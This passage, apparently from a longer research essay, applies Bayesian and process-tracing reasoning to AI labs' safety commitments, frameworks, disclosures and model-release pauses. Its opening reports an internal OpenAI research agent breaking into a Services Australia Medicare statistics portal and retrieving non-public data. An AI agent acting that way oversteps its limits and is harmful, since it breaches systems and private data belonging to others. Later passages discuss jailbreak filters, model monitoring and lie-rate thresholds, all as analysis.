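Some information reaches the public only after researchers have drawn their conclusions. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. The government learned of the breach in September, and Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported the prime minister's anger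 at the delay.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives dates that divide the delay into three parts. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, at most 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. At least another 29 days passed before the company emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials learned of the incident nine days after the email.

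Each part needs its own explanation. The first may only show that OpenAI wasn't looking for such incidents. The government caused the third. The 29 days in the middle are the best evidence of OpenAI's choices, but they have several possible explanations, including careful checking, legal review and reluctance to admit the breach. OpenAI's internal messages from those weeks could help distinguish between these explanations. The almost 100 pages of messages that did become public came from the Australian side after a senator asked for them.

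Late disclosure can also hide a possible cause. Anyone trying in August to explain why OpenAI had paused work on its Astra model could not have considered the Medicare breach, although the security team already knew about it. The breach may have had nothing to do with the pause, but a researcher would want to check. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The Australian documents are a partial exception, and they became public only because the incident involved a government.

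### What a missing document proves

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) examines the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which is not strictly true under Bayes' rule. If finding a document would support an explanation, searching for it and not finding it must count against the explanation at least a little. How much depends on how likely the document was to come to light.

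Suppose the explanation is that competition made a company drop a safety commitment. If so, a memo estimating the lost revenue probably exists, with a probability of 0.8. Under a rival explanation the probability is 0.1. If *d* is the chance that an existing memo becomes available to the researcher, the likelihood ratio for not finding it is:

(1 − 0.8*d*) / (1 − 0.1*d*)

| Chance of disclosure | Probability of finding no memo if competition was the cause | Probability under the rival | Likelihood ratio | Probability of competition, starting from even odds |
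|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.96 | 0.995 | 0.96 | 49% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 24% |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 18% |

If researchers had a 5% chance of finding the memo if it existed, which is a reasonable guess for an internal memo at a private company, its absence would barely count against the explanation. If the chance were 90%, which a thorough court-ordered search might achieve, its absence would cut the explanation's odds to less than a third. Even complete disclosure wouldn't rule out the explanation, because executives might have discussed the revenue without writing anything down.

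Finding the memo, by contrast, multiplies the odds by eight whatever the chance of disclosure, as long as that chance is the same under both explanations. The chance often differs between documents, because a company would rather release a memo that shows concern for safety than one that shows concern for revenue. If a safety memo had the same probabilities of existing, 0.8 and 0.1, but a 60% chance of release if it existed, its absence would multiply the odds by 0.52/0.94, or about 0.55. So when a company says that safety drove a decision but publishes no supporting documents from the time, their absence weakens its account more than the absence of an embarrassing memo weakens its critics' account. The company may still have good reasons to keep a safety memo private, such as protecting security details, which would lower the 60% figure.

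Fairfield and Charman caution that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously, and this applies to the chance of disclosure too. A researcher can at least base an estimate on past experience of how many documents of the same type have emerged from comparable companies. Documents that do emerge still need interpreting. In *Archives and Inference*, a study of documentary evidence in the debate over American entry into the Second World War, Darnton (2018) quotes Alexander George and Andrew Bennett's warning that the scope for misreading archival documents is "enormous".

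### Critics and journalists select too

Calvin's criticism of Anthropic also listed nine items, ranging from its work on custom chips to the loss of its unilateral commitments to slow down. Equal numbers of failings and sacrifices don't show that the two balance, because each man chose items to support his case. Amodei replied that the first four items were ordinary business, and conceded that the company could have handled the last three better. The exchange helps show which events to investigate, and Amodei's concessions are more useful evidence than either total.

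Critics also time what they publish. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a public statement accused the company of recklessness. It now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety said in a press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined" a coalition in signing. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the center led the statement. The two descriptions are compatible, but the first makes the campaign sound more spontaneous. The signatures show that many distinguished people share a judgement, but most signatories presumably relied on the same public record, so the signatures are not a thousand independent observations.

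Paraphrases can change what someone said. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon wrote on X that both Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. In a television interview that month, Amodei insisted that Coxon had not mainly been expressing concerns about Anthropic. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) points out that Coxon rejected that reading almost immediately. So8res is the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, himself a critic, who published the post on the day of the share sale.

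Journalists also have to choose what to report, and conflict makes a better story than a test completed on time. In November, Amodei disputed how Axios had reported his views on AI and free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) covered his objections for Axios, so the outlet was reporting on a dispute over its own work. In such cases, a researcher should check the full recording or post.

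### Admissions and sacrifices

A statement against interest is one that harms the person making it. Courts sometimes accept such statements when they would reject other second-hand evidence, because people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. Suppose a company would admit to releasing a model before finishing its safety tests with a probability of 0.20 if it had done so and 0.01 if it had not. The likelihood ratio for the admission is 20, compared with 1.06 for the claim "we did it for safety".

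A statement that looks damaging can still serve the speaker. When AI executives warned in September 2026 that their own systems could endanger humanity, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what they had to gain. Such a warning implies that the product is extremely powerful, and it can build support for rules that the company wants. Nolan reported that Anthropic also told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In a share-sale filing, such a warning protects the company from lawsuits. A researcher therefore has to ask which of the speaker's interests the statement harms and who its audience was. An engineer who admits to a colleague that a test was too easy has less to gain from the statement.

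Costly acts deserve more weight than words, but the size of the cost matters less than which companies would be willing to bear it. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that an expensive qualification can reveal a worker's ability if it is harder for less able workers to obtain. Similarly, holding back a model reveals a company's priorities only if a company with other priorities would have been much less likely to do it. If the probability of holding back is 0.6 for a company that puts safety first and 0.1 for one that doesn't, the first company is six times as likely to do it. If the company also lacked the chips to serve the model widely, either kind of company would probably have waited. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.75, the safety-first company is only 1.2 times as likely to hold back.

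Several items on Amodei's list raise this problem, and he acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Supporting California's safety law lost Anthropic political goodwill, but the law also binds its competitors. Its recent gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund was expensive, but it was also good publicity for a company about to sell shares. These motives make the acts more probable for an insincere company, which lowers the likelihood ratio in favor of sincerity, though they don't rule sincerity out.

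Companies can fake a sacrifice by announcing a delay that engineering problems had already made unavoidable, or by giving up a product they expected to fail. Project schedules and sales forecasts from before the announcement would show whether a company had done this. Outsiders can sometimes confirm that a sacrifice is real. Amodei says that competitors use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it. If their sales material does so, that would be good evidence that the safeguards lose Anthropic customers, because competitors have no reason to make its sacrifices look genuine. Sacrifices that a company never publicised are even more convincing, since it can't have made them to impress outsiders.

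## Why labs adopted safety frameworks

Between September 2023 and March 2025, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, although no law yet required them to. Public sources can be used to test four of the rival explanations set out earlier: conviction (a sincere belief that the policy would reduce risk), anticipation of regulation, imitation of other firms, and a request from government. These sources contain almost nothing on commercial competition or staff pressure, so the test can only compare these four explanations with each other.

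### From one proposal to twelve frameworks

The idea for safety frameworks came from outside the companies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published on 26 September 2023, gave the first full public statement of it. METR was then still ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Under the proposal, a developer would stop deploying its models or building more capable ones if its protections fell behind the models' capabilities.

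Anthropic published its RSP a week before METR's publication, but METR had been consulting "several parties" before it published. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, given that November, Anthropic's chief executive credited ARC with first suggesting such policies.

OpenAI followed in October 2023, when it announced a new team and a planned "Risk-Informed Development Policy" in *Frontier risk and preparedness*. In December it published the policy as the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that OpenAI would score each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and deploy only models that scored medium or below. Google DeepMind's framework came out in May 2024. Karnofsky (2024) noted in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* that Google DeepMind, unlike the other two companies, had not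 yet decided which safeguards went with which level of capability.

Four days after DeepMind published its framework, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable. In the extreme, a company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened (MLex, 2025).

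| First framework published | Developers | Nearest summit |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | UK summit, six weeks later |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | UK summit, almost seven weeks earlier |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Seoul summit, four days later |
| Later in 2024 | Naver, Magic | None close |
| February to March 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia | Paris summit, 10–11 February 2025 |

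METR counted twelve developers with frameworks in March 2025, and Zhu found the same twelve in September 2026. All twelve are among the twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments. METR lists six of the other eight as having published no framework. The remaining two are IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

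### What the advocates wanted

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop and promote the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, later described three aims for them in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policies were meant to press companies to build safeguards, because a company that had called a model unsafe without some protection would be embarrassed not to have it ready. They were also meant to serve as a trial run for regulation and to build a shared understanding of when AI systems become dangerous and what to do about it. He says a substantial voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal.

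Karnofsky is a good source on what the advocates wanted, but a weaker one on why Anthropic's executives agreed in 2023, because he began advising the company on the policy about a year later. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He also led the 2026 revision that removed the pause commitment, so he has a reason to remember pausing as unimportant.

His account can be checked against documents written before anyone knew how the policies would turn out. The first two aims pass this hoop test. In 2023 METR wrote that RSPs would help developers decide which protections to prioritise and would provide a "testbed" for later rules, and Karnofsky gave similar reasons in 2024. The third aim is less prominent in those documents, though Karnofsky did write about building consensus in 2024.

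The evidence on pausing is mixed. METR's proposal had an escape clause for a developer whose less cautious competitors were racing ahead, which supports Karnofsky's memory. But METR also listed readiness to pause as a key component of a good policy. Even if the advocates cared more about other things, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the company's commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment as perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP.

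### Anthropic, the first adopter

A government request can explain the RSP only if it came before Anthropic decided to write it. Britain's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked companies for their safety policies in September 2023, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023). Amodei told the summit that he had spent 10–20% of his time on the RSP for three months and that a co-founder had spent half of theirs. Anthropic published the RSP on 19 September, so this work would have started in June, and the British request fails the hoop test.

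The voluntary commitments that the White House announced on 21 July also came too late, and they didn't cover the same thing. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that the companies promised to test their models but did not say how the results would affect release decisions, which is the core of an RSP. The White House could still have made an earlier request in private, since Vice-President Kamala Harris had met the heads of leading labs in May.

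The British request closely resembles the RSP. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists "responsible capability scaling" first among the nine areas that officials asked about. The resemblance most likely comes from a common source. When METR mentioned the parties it had been consulting, it cited a speech by Donelan, a press release from a California state senator and Anthropic's announcement in a footnote.

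The hypothesis that Anthropic imitated other firms also fails its hoop test, because no major AI company had a framework to copy. Anthropic instead modelled its "AI safety levels" on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories and took the basic idea from ARC. Amodei's acknowledgement of ARC is close to a smoking gun for the advocates' influence, because he had more to gain by presenting the idea as Anthropic's own. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic took up the idea first.

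The hypothesis that labs anticipated regulation passes a hoop test. Amodei called RSPs a "prototype" for regulation within six weeks of Anthropic publishing one, so executives did have future rules in mind. But there is little sign that they were preparing for a particular law. By contrast, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* was written for that purpose, and takes its definitions of the models and risks it covers from California's law and the EU AI Act. Anthropic seems to have wanted to influence rules that nobody had written yet. Its motive could have been public-spirited, or it could have been self-interested, since a company has less to change if a law is modeled on its own policy.

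The evidence for conviction consists of straws in the wind, most of which point the same way. Executives devoted time to the RSP, but a company hoping to influence legislation would have done so too. Amodei also said that several safety and security teams had greatly increased their hiring to meet the RSP's requirements, which payroll records could confirm. The most persuasive evidence may be co-founder Sam McCandlish's explanation, in VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*, that the board had to approve changes because a company that tests its own models faces "a temptation to make the tests too easy". A company that wanted the policy only for show would have had little reason to mention that temptation.

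Conviction and anticipation of regulation both remain possible explanations. They are compatible, since people who believe that AI is dangerous often want laws about it. Drafts from the summer of 2023 might show which mattered more, especially if executives discussed how much a pause would cost.

### Microsoft, a late adopter

Microsoft signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and published its framework in February 2025, days before the Paris summit. Because the government request came before the framework, it passes the hoop test as an explanation of Microsoft's decision, although it failed that test in Anthropic's case.

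The publication date provides stronger evidence. The two summits were 38 weeks apart. If Microsoft was going to publish in that period anyway, and every week was equally likely, the probability of it publishing in the last two weeks would be about 0.05. If it was working to the deadline, the probability might be 0.7. The likelihood ratio is about 13, nearly as high as for the invented memo in the earlier example of a smoking gun. The ratio would be much lower against the rival explanation that Microsoft had its own reasons for the framework and saved the announcement for a summit.

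Microsoft's earlier inaction counts against the rival explanation that it acted only on conviction or only copied others, since it would then probably have moved sooner. By the end of 2023, it could have copied Anthropic or its close partner OpenAI. It was also one of six companies that answered the British government's request that October. *AI Safety Policies*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, found that the companies' documents fell short of the government's list of 42 practices. Yet Microsoft published a framework only after promising one by a set date. The delay is weak, "straw-in-the-wind" evidence, because a large company can take a year to agree on a document.

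The wording of Microsoft's framework shows that it copied from OpenAI's. Passages METR collected from the frameworks show that Microsoft rates capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI did in its first framework. The labels alone prove little, since security engineers have long used the same scale for software flaws. But Microsoft's critical level for weapons involves helping an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat", and OpenAI had used those words for its own critical level since 2023. They appear in neither METR's proposal nor the Seoul commitments, so a common source is unlikely. The phrase is smoking-gun evidence of borrowing, but borrowing explains the form of Microsoft's framework, not the decision to have one.

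Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" is weaker evidence. It resembles DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels", but Anthropic also used the term "Capability Thresholds", and the Seoul commitments required every signatory to set thresholds.

Companies seem to have copied the outline of a framework more readily than its most demanding parts. All twelve frameworks describe some form of oversight and a process for updating the policy. But according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company that adopted every leading practice already used by any of its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

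The hypothesis that Microsoft adopted its framework in anticipation of regulation passes only an easy hoop test: the EU AI Act was already in force, and officials were drafting its code of practice. No new frameworks appeared shortly before the EU's duties began in August 2025 or California's in January 2026, as we would expect if legal deadlines had driven companies to adopt them. Companies did revise existing frameworks and write additional documents around those dates. Zhu's collection includes a version of xAI's framework dated 30 December 2025, two days before California's law took effect. In its 2026 revision, Microsoft moved from reviewing its framework every six months to at least every twelve, and said it was adjusting to "regulatory obligations".

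The government request is therefore the best explanation of when Microsoft published, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft signed at Seoul. Signing required little of companies, because they could set their own thresholds, had almost nine months to write a framework and faced no penalty for missing the deadline. It required even less of companies that already had frameworks, and OpenAI (2024) described the commitments as in line with steps it had already taken. A weak motive could have been enough, such as not wanting to be missing from a list that competitors had joined.

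Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that frameworks must help to address emerging risks. He would probably have said so whatever Microsoft's reasons for adopting one. The British government's records of the negotiations would be more useful evidence of those reasons, and researchers could request them under freedom of information law.

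### Whether the RSP changed what Anthropic did

A company can adopt a framework for good reasons and then ignore it. Karnofsky's best evidence that Anthropic did not ignore its RSP is its models' resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. The RSP required models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons to resist jailbreaks. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models this resistant without something very like the RSP.

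He says researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers, largely because the RSP required strong resistance. Many departments then had to cooperate. Engineers built the filters into products, other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and partners that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. He says everyone knew that the company's leaders had publicly declared the goal, and that a senior officer followed decisions that might affect it.

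The rival hypothesis is decoupling, in which the RSP did not influence the decision. Anthropic would have built the filters anyway, perhaps because it feared a scandal, and cited the RSP afterwards. Karnofsky accepts that this can happen elsewhere, and he thinks a commitment made just "to look good" probably has little or no effect.

His testimony deserves some weight because he watched much of the work and admits things that don't flatter Anthropic. He is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks was worth the effort. He also worries that the RSP's focus on preventing theft of the models led the company to neglect more routine security, and says that staff disagreed about what the security standard required. But the current RSP relies on publicly declared goals without the threat of a pause, so he has an interest in showing that declared goals drove the work.

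Karnofsky's account passes a hoop test on the order of events, since Anthropic published the requirement in 2023 and the classifiers in early 2025, but the order would be the same if fear of scandal had driven the work. The filters' coverage is more informative. Anthropic aimed its strongest filters at the narrow group of weapons topics that the RSP singled out, while a company worried about its image had at least as much reason to protect against more common embarrassments. If the probability of this narrow focus is 0.8 when the RSP drove the work and 0.3 when it didn't, the likelihood ratio is 2.7, which favours Karnofsky's account but doesn't settle the matter.

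Internal records could settle whether the empty-policy hypothesis is true. A message showing that a manager refused a large customer an exemption because of the RSP, and lost the sale, would be a smoking gun against it. Records showing that large customers always got their exemptions would support the hypothesis, as would a budget showing that Anthropic had funded the same work on the same scale before it had an RSP. Karnofsky recalls colleagues objecting to changes in the filters because the company would have to explain them in its next public report on its safeguards, and the colleagues' messages from the time could confirm this.

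### What compliance scores leave out

The White House commitments offer evidence about more companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed them by 2024. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model, was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

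*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company only on what it had disclosed about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team then settled the rest. The paper acknowledges that a zero on model weight security could therefore mean either poor security or good security that the company kept secret.

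Even a perfectly accurate score would describe an outcome without explaining it. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, but they already had a commercial reason to advertise this. Most got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. To attribute a company's conduct to the commitments, a researcher would need to know what the company would have done without them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report this.

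The differences between companies raise the same problem. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. The first group may have done better because it had more time, but the researchers think it more likely that its business practices already suited the commitments. A process tracer could take a single indicator, such as Anthropic's programme for detecting insider threats, and find out when the programme began, who approved its funding and whether they mentioned the White House.

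### Applying a finding to other companies

Most of the seven companies behind the early 2025 frameworks had made the same promise with the same deadline and could read one another's drafts as they appeared, so the frameworks are not seven separate confirmations of one explanation. Anthropologists call this lack of independence Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who objected in the 1880s to a comparison of marriage customs across societies because some societies might have copied their customs from others.

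The finding about Anthropic doesn't apply to later adopters, because those companies could copy the RSP that Anthropic had already published. Anthropic intended its policy to be copied, and told the British government that it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

The finding about Microsoft applies more readily to Amazon and Meta because both had signed the White House and Seoul commitments and published their frameworks within a week of Microsoft's. A researcher should still check at least one fact about each company that could disprove the explanation, such as whether staff had begun drafting before the Seoul commitments.

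A promise to governments was evidently not enough to make every signatory adopt a framework. Inflection AI also signed both sets of commitments but is on METR's list of companies without one. Most of its staff had moved to Microsoft in early 2024, and it had stopped competing at the frontier. Mistral AI is on the list too, although its home country hosted the summit by which frameworks were due. A study of Microsoft should therefore also examine why it kept its promise when others did not.

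Karnofsky's claim about jailbreaks should be applied more narrowly. He thinks public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and his example depended on an officer who kept track of decisions across the company. Before assuming that another lab's framework had a similar effect, a researcher should find out whether anyone there had the authority to enforce it, and whether the lab ever gave up anything it wanted in order to comply.

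## Why commitments were late or unmet, and why releases were held back

A late promise and a model held back for safety need different investigations. When a promise is late, the rival explanations are reasons the company didn't do the work, such as low priority, too few staff or a wish to avoid being bound. The best evidence is drafts, budgets and staff numbers. When a company holds back a model, the rival explanations are reasons other than safety, such as unfinished engineering or a shortage of chips, so a researcher has to find out what else was ready at the time. Companies usually announce a delay for safety but rarely mention a missed deadline, so researchers often have no stated reason to test when a promise is late.

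### xAI's safety framework

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, agreed in the Seoul commitments to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. On 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened, it published an eight-page draft that covered only models it was not yet developing. xAI promised an updated version within three months. The Midas Project noticed that 10 May had passed without one, and TechCrunch reported the lapse three days later. xAI published the finished framework on 20 August, 102 days late.

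Two dated documents are enough to establish the lateness, but the reason for it is much harder to find. xAI published no account of any of the four revisions that Zhu found, so its silence about this one is not evidence of the reason.

The framework may have been a low priority for xAI. The company launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, so it could finish a large project that summer when it wanted to. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for launching the model without a system card. xAI published the card on 20 August, the same day as the framework.

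A shortage of safety staff would explain why both documents were late and why they appeared together. But xAI could pay for one of the world's largest computing clusters, so it could also have hired people to revise eight pages. Unless it tried to recruit and failed, the shortage would be more a result of low priority than a competing explanation. Job advertisements and hiring dates would show whether xAI had trouble recruiting.

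If executives deliberately avoided publishing the framework on time, they must have had something to lose by publishing it. Grok 4 is the obvious candidate, because a framework finished in May could have applied to it at launch. The framework came out six weeks after the launch. The probability of it coming out after the launch is perhaps 0.9 if executives were avoiding it, and might be 0.6 if they were neglecting it, since a neglected document could appear at any time, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.5 in favor of avoidance.

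The text of the August version doesn't help much either. xAI set numerical limits, which many companies avoid, but one limit allowed it to deploy a model that lied in just under half of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. A company trying to escape constraint would like such a lenient limit, but a company that had given the matter little thought might also choose it.

European law may explain why xAI published its framework in August. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August, and xAI had just signed the safety chapter of the code of practice, which requires a framework. This would not explain why xAI missed its May deadline.

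| Evidence | Test | Explanation it helps |
|---|---|---|
| xAI launched Grok 4 between the missed deadline and the framework | Straw in the wind | Low priority |
| The framework and the Grok 4 system card came out together | Straw in the wind | Lack of staff |
| The framework followed the launch by six weeks | Straw in the wind | Avoidance |
| *Missing:* dated drafts, and messages about when to publish | Possible smoking gun | Avoidance, if a finished draft existed in May; low priority, if nobody had worked on one |

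Low priority and avoidance are level on this evidence.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it ten months after the announcement.

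Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Leike saw first-hand what the team received, though he left in a dispute. Kahn's sources were anonymous and may have discussed the matter with Leike or one another, so their accounts cannot be counted as independent confirmations.

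Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. That summer, senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, answered that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The original announcement partly supports him, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But the company had tied the 20% to aligning superintelligent AI, a much narrower subject than safety.

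Whether OpenAI broke the promise also depends on how the promised share is calculated. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It might have owed alignment research 20 units in each of the four years, or only 5 units a year for a total of 20. If its total capacity doubled every year, 5 units would be 5% of the total in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the share. The four years also do not end until July 2027. The public evidence therefore supports only the finding that the team did not receive 20% of OpenAI's computing power while it existed.

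There are at least four possible explanations for that. OpenAI may have been so short of chips that every team went without. Its leaders may have preferred to use chips for products. The team may have lost influence after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's attempt to remove Altman. Or the leaders may have intended the company-wide reading all along. A shortage can't be the whole explanation, because reserving a share for one purpose matters only when there isn't enough for everyone. It would still matter whether OpenAI cut every research team's share of chips equally or cut this team's more.

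| Evidence | Test | Explanation it helps |
|---|---|---|
| People familiar with the team reported repeated refusals | Hoop test, passed by the first three explanations | None of those three over the others |
| OpenAI wrote in 2023 that many teams would contribute | Straw in the wind | Company-wide reading |
| Kwon set out that reading a year later, after OpenAI had dissolved the team | Straw in the wind | Any of the other three |
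| *Missing:* monthly records of the chips each team requested and received | Hoop tests for three explanations | Shortage, if all teams lost the same share; preference for products, if research lost out to them; loss of influence, if refusals began after November 2023 |

The shortage and the preference for products are level, and the public record does little to separate either from a loss of influence.

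Outsiders can often tell that a company has not kept a public promise, but the reason for its inaction may not be recorded even inside the company. Executives who postpone a launch have to tell engineers, salespeople and customers, whereas a draft can go unfinished without anyone sending a message. A researcher who obtained all of xAI's emails from May 2025 might therefore find nothing about the deadline.

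### Four months without a general release of Mythos

In February 2026, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It announced one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, but did not make such models generally available until June. In the meantime, Constantin reported, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had delayed general release because it was waiting for stronger safeguards against hacking.

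Anthropic had given a similar explanation in April, which makes the October one less likely to be a product of hindsight. In April it said it would try out new safeguards on a less capable Opus model before offering Mythos-class models widely, and later that month it released Claude Opus 4.7 with such safeguards. If unfinished safeguards were the reason for waiting, there should be signs of work on them between April and June, and there are, so the explanation passes a hoop test. The test is fairly easy to pass, because Anthropic would eventually have needed the safeguards whatever the reason for the delay.

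The choice of partners is more informative about whether a shortage of computing capacity was the reason. A company that was simply short of chips would probably have raised the price or served its largest customers first. The probability of choosing cyber defenders might be 0.8 if safeguards were the reason and 0.2 if a shortage was, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. But if Anthropic was short of chips and also saw that safety was a more respectable reason to give, the probability of choosing defenders might be 0.7, and the ratio would fall to about 1.1.

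Government pressure is a weaker explanation for the delay. If Anthropic had been waiting for officials to agree, they should have agreed by the time it released the models in June. But according to *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026), the White House had shut down the company's flagship models by 16 June. Officials may have objected from the start, but if Anthropic released the models anyway, their objections were not enough to hold the models back. The shutdown is strong evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a private agreement that later collapsed would also fit the dates.

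Publicity is harder to dismiss as a motive, since a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful it is. An analysis from Fudan University describes Anthropic's positioning on cybersecurity as part of a safety narrative that strengthens its place in the market. But four months is a long time to give up general sales. In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If a competitor needed about eight months from February to come that close, half of Anthropic's lead in this skill had passed before the general release. That would be a lot to give up for publicity, unless the company lacked the chips to serve more customers anyway.

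Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. Few people had heard of Anthropic then, so publicity would have been a weak motive. But Amodei was speaking after ChatGPT's success had made the delay look like a sacrifice, which nobody could have been sure of in advance, so his account only slightly favours the safeguards explanation.

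| Evidence | Test | Explanation it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announced a plan for safeguards in April and tried them on another model | Hoop test, passed | Safeguards |
| Only cyber defenders had access | Moderate evidence against a shortage alone | Safeguards; publicity; a shortage with safety as the excuse |
| The White House shut the models down soon after release | Hoop test, probably failed by government pressure | All the others |
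| Anthropic held back the first Claude | Straw in the wind | Safeguards |
| *Missing:* forecasts of computing capacity from February to June, with test results for the safeguards | Near doubly decisive | Safeguards, if Anthropic had spare chips and the safeguards kept failing; a shortage, if the reverse |

The evidence supports two explanations equally well. Anthropic may have delayed the release until its safeguards were ready, or it may have been waiting for chips and given the safeguards as its reason. Both may also be true, since a company short of chips loses little by delaying a release to work on safety.

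### What Anthropic paused in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed more delays in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). News organisations disagreed about what he had announced. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model. CNN's Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause on general release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applied the six weeks to the release as well. The passages that Johnson and StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quote from the essay describe three separate measures:

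| Measure | What Anthropic held back | Length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models, including some planned launches | Until the classifiers improve | Its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, were not good enough for more capable models |
| Internal limit | Full use of one frontier model inside the company | Not stated | It needed more testing and stronger monitoring and controls |
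| Training delay | Pretraining, the first stage of training, for the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | It wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment |

Customers kept the models they already had, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released on 9 November (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Smaller-scale internal research also continued, and Amodei expected it to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay in training.

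Amodei described the release pause as recent, but Anthropic released models on 9 November. The pause either began after that date, at most three weeks before he announced it, or began earlier and then ended or allowed exceptions. Before trying to explain the pause, a researcher would need to know when it began and which models it postponed. The most important evidence would then be the classifiers' test results and the standard Anthropic had applied to the models it released on 9 November. If the classifiers had met that standard but fallen short of a stricter one for stronger models, Amodei's reason would look sound.

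### Why Anthropic delayed training

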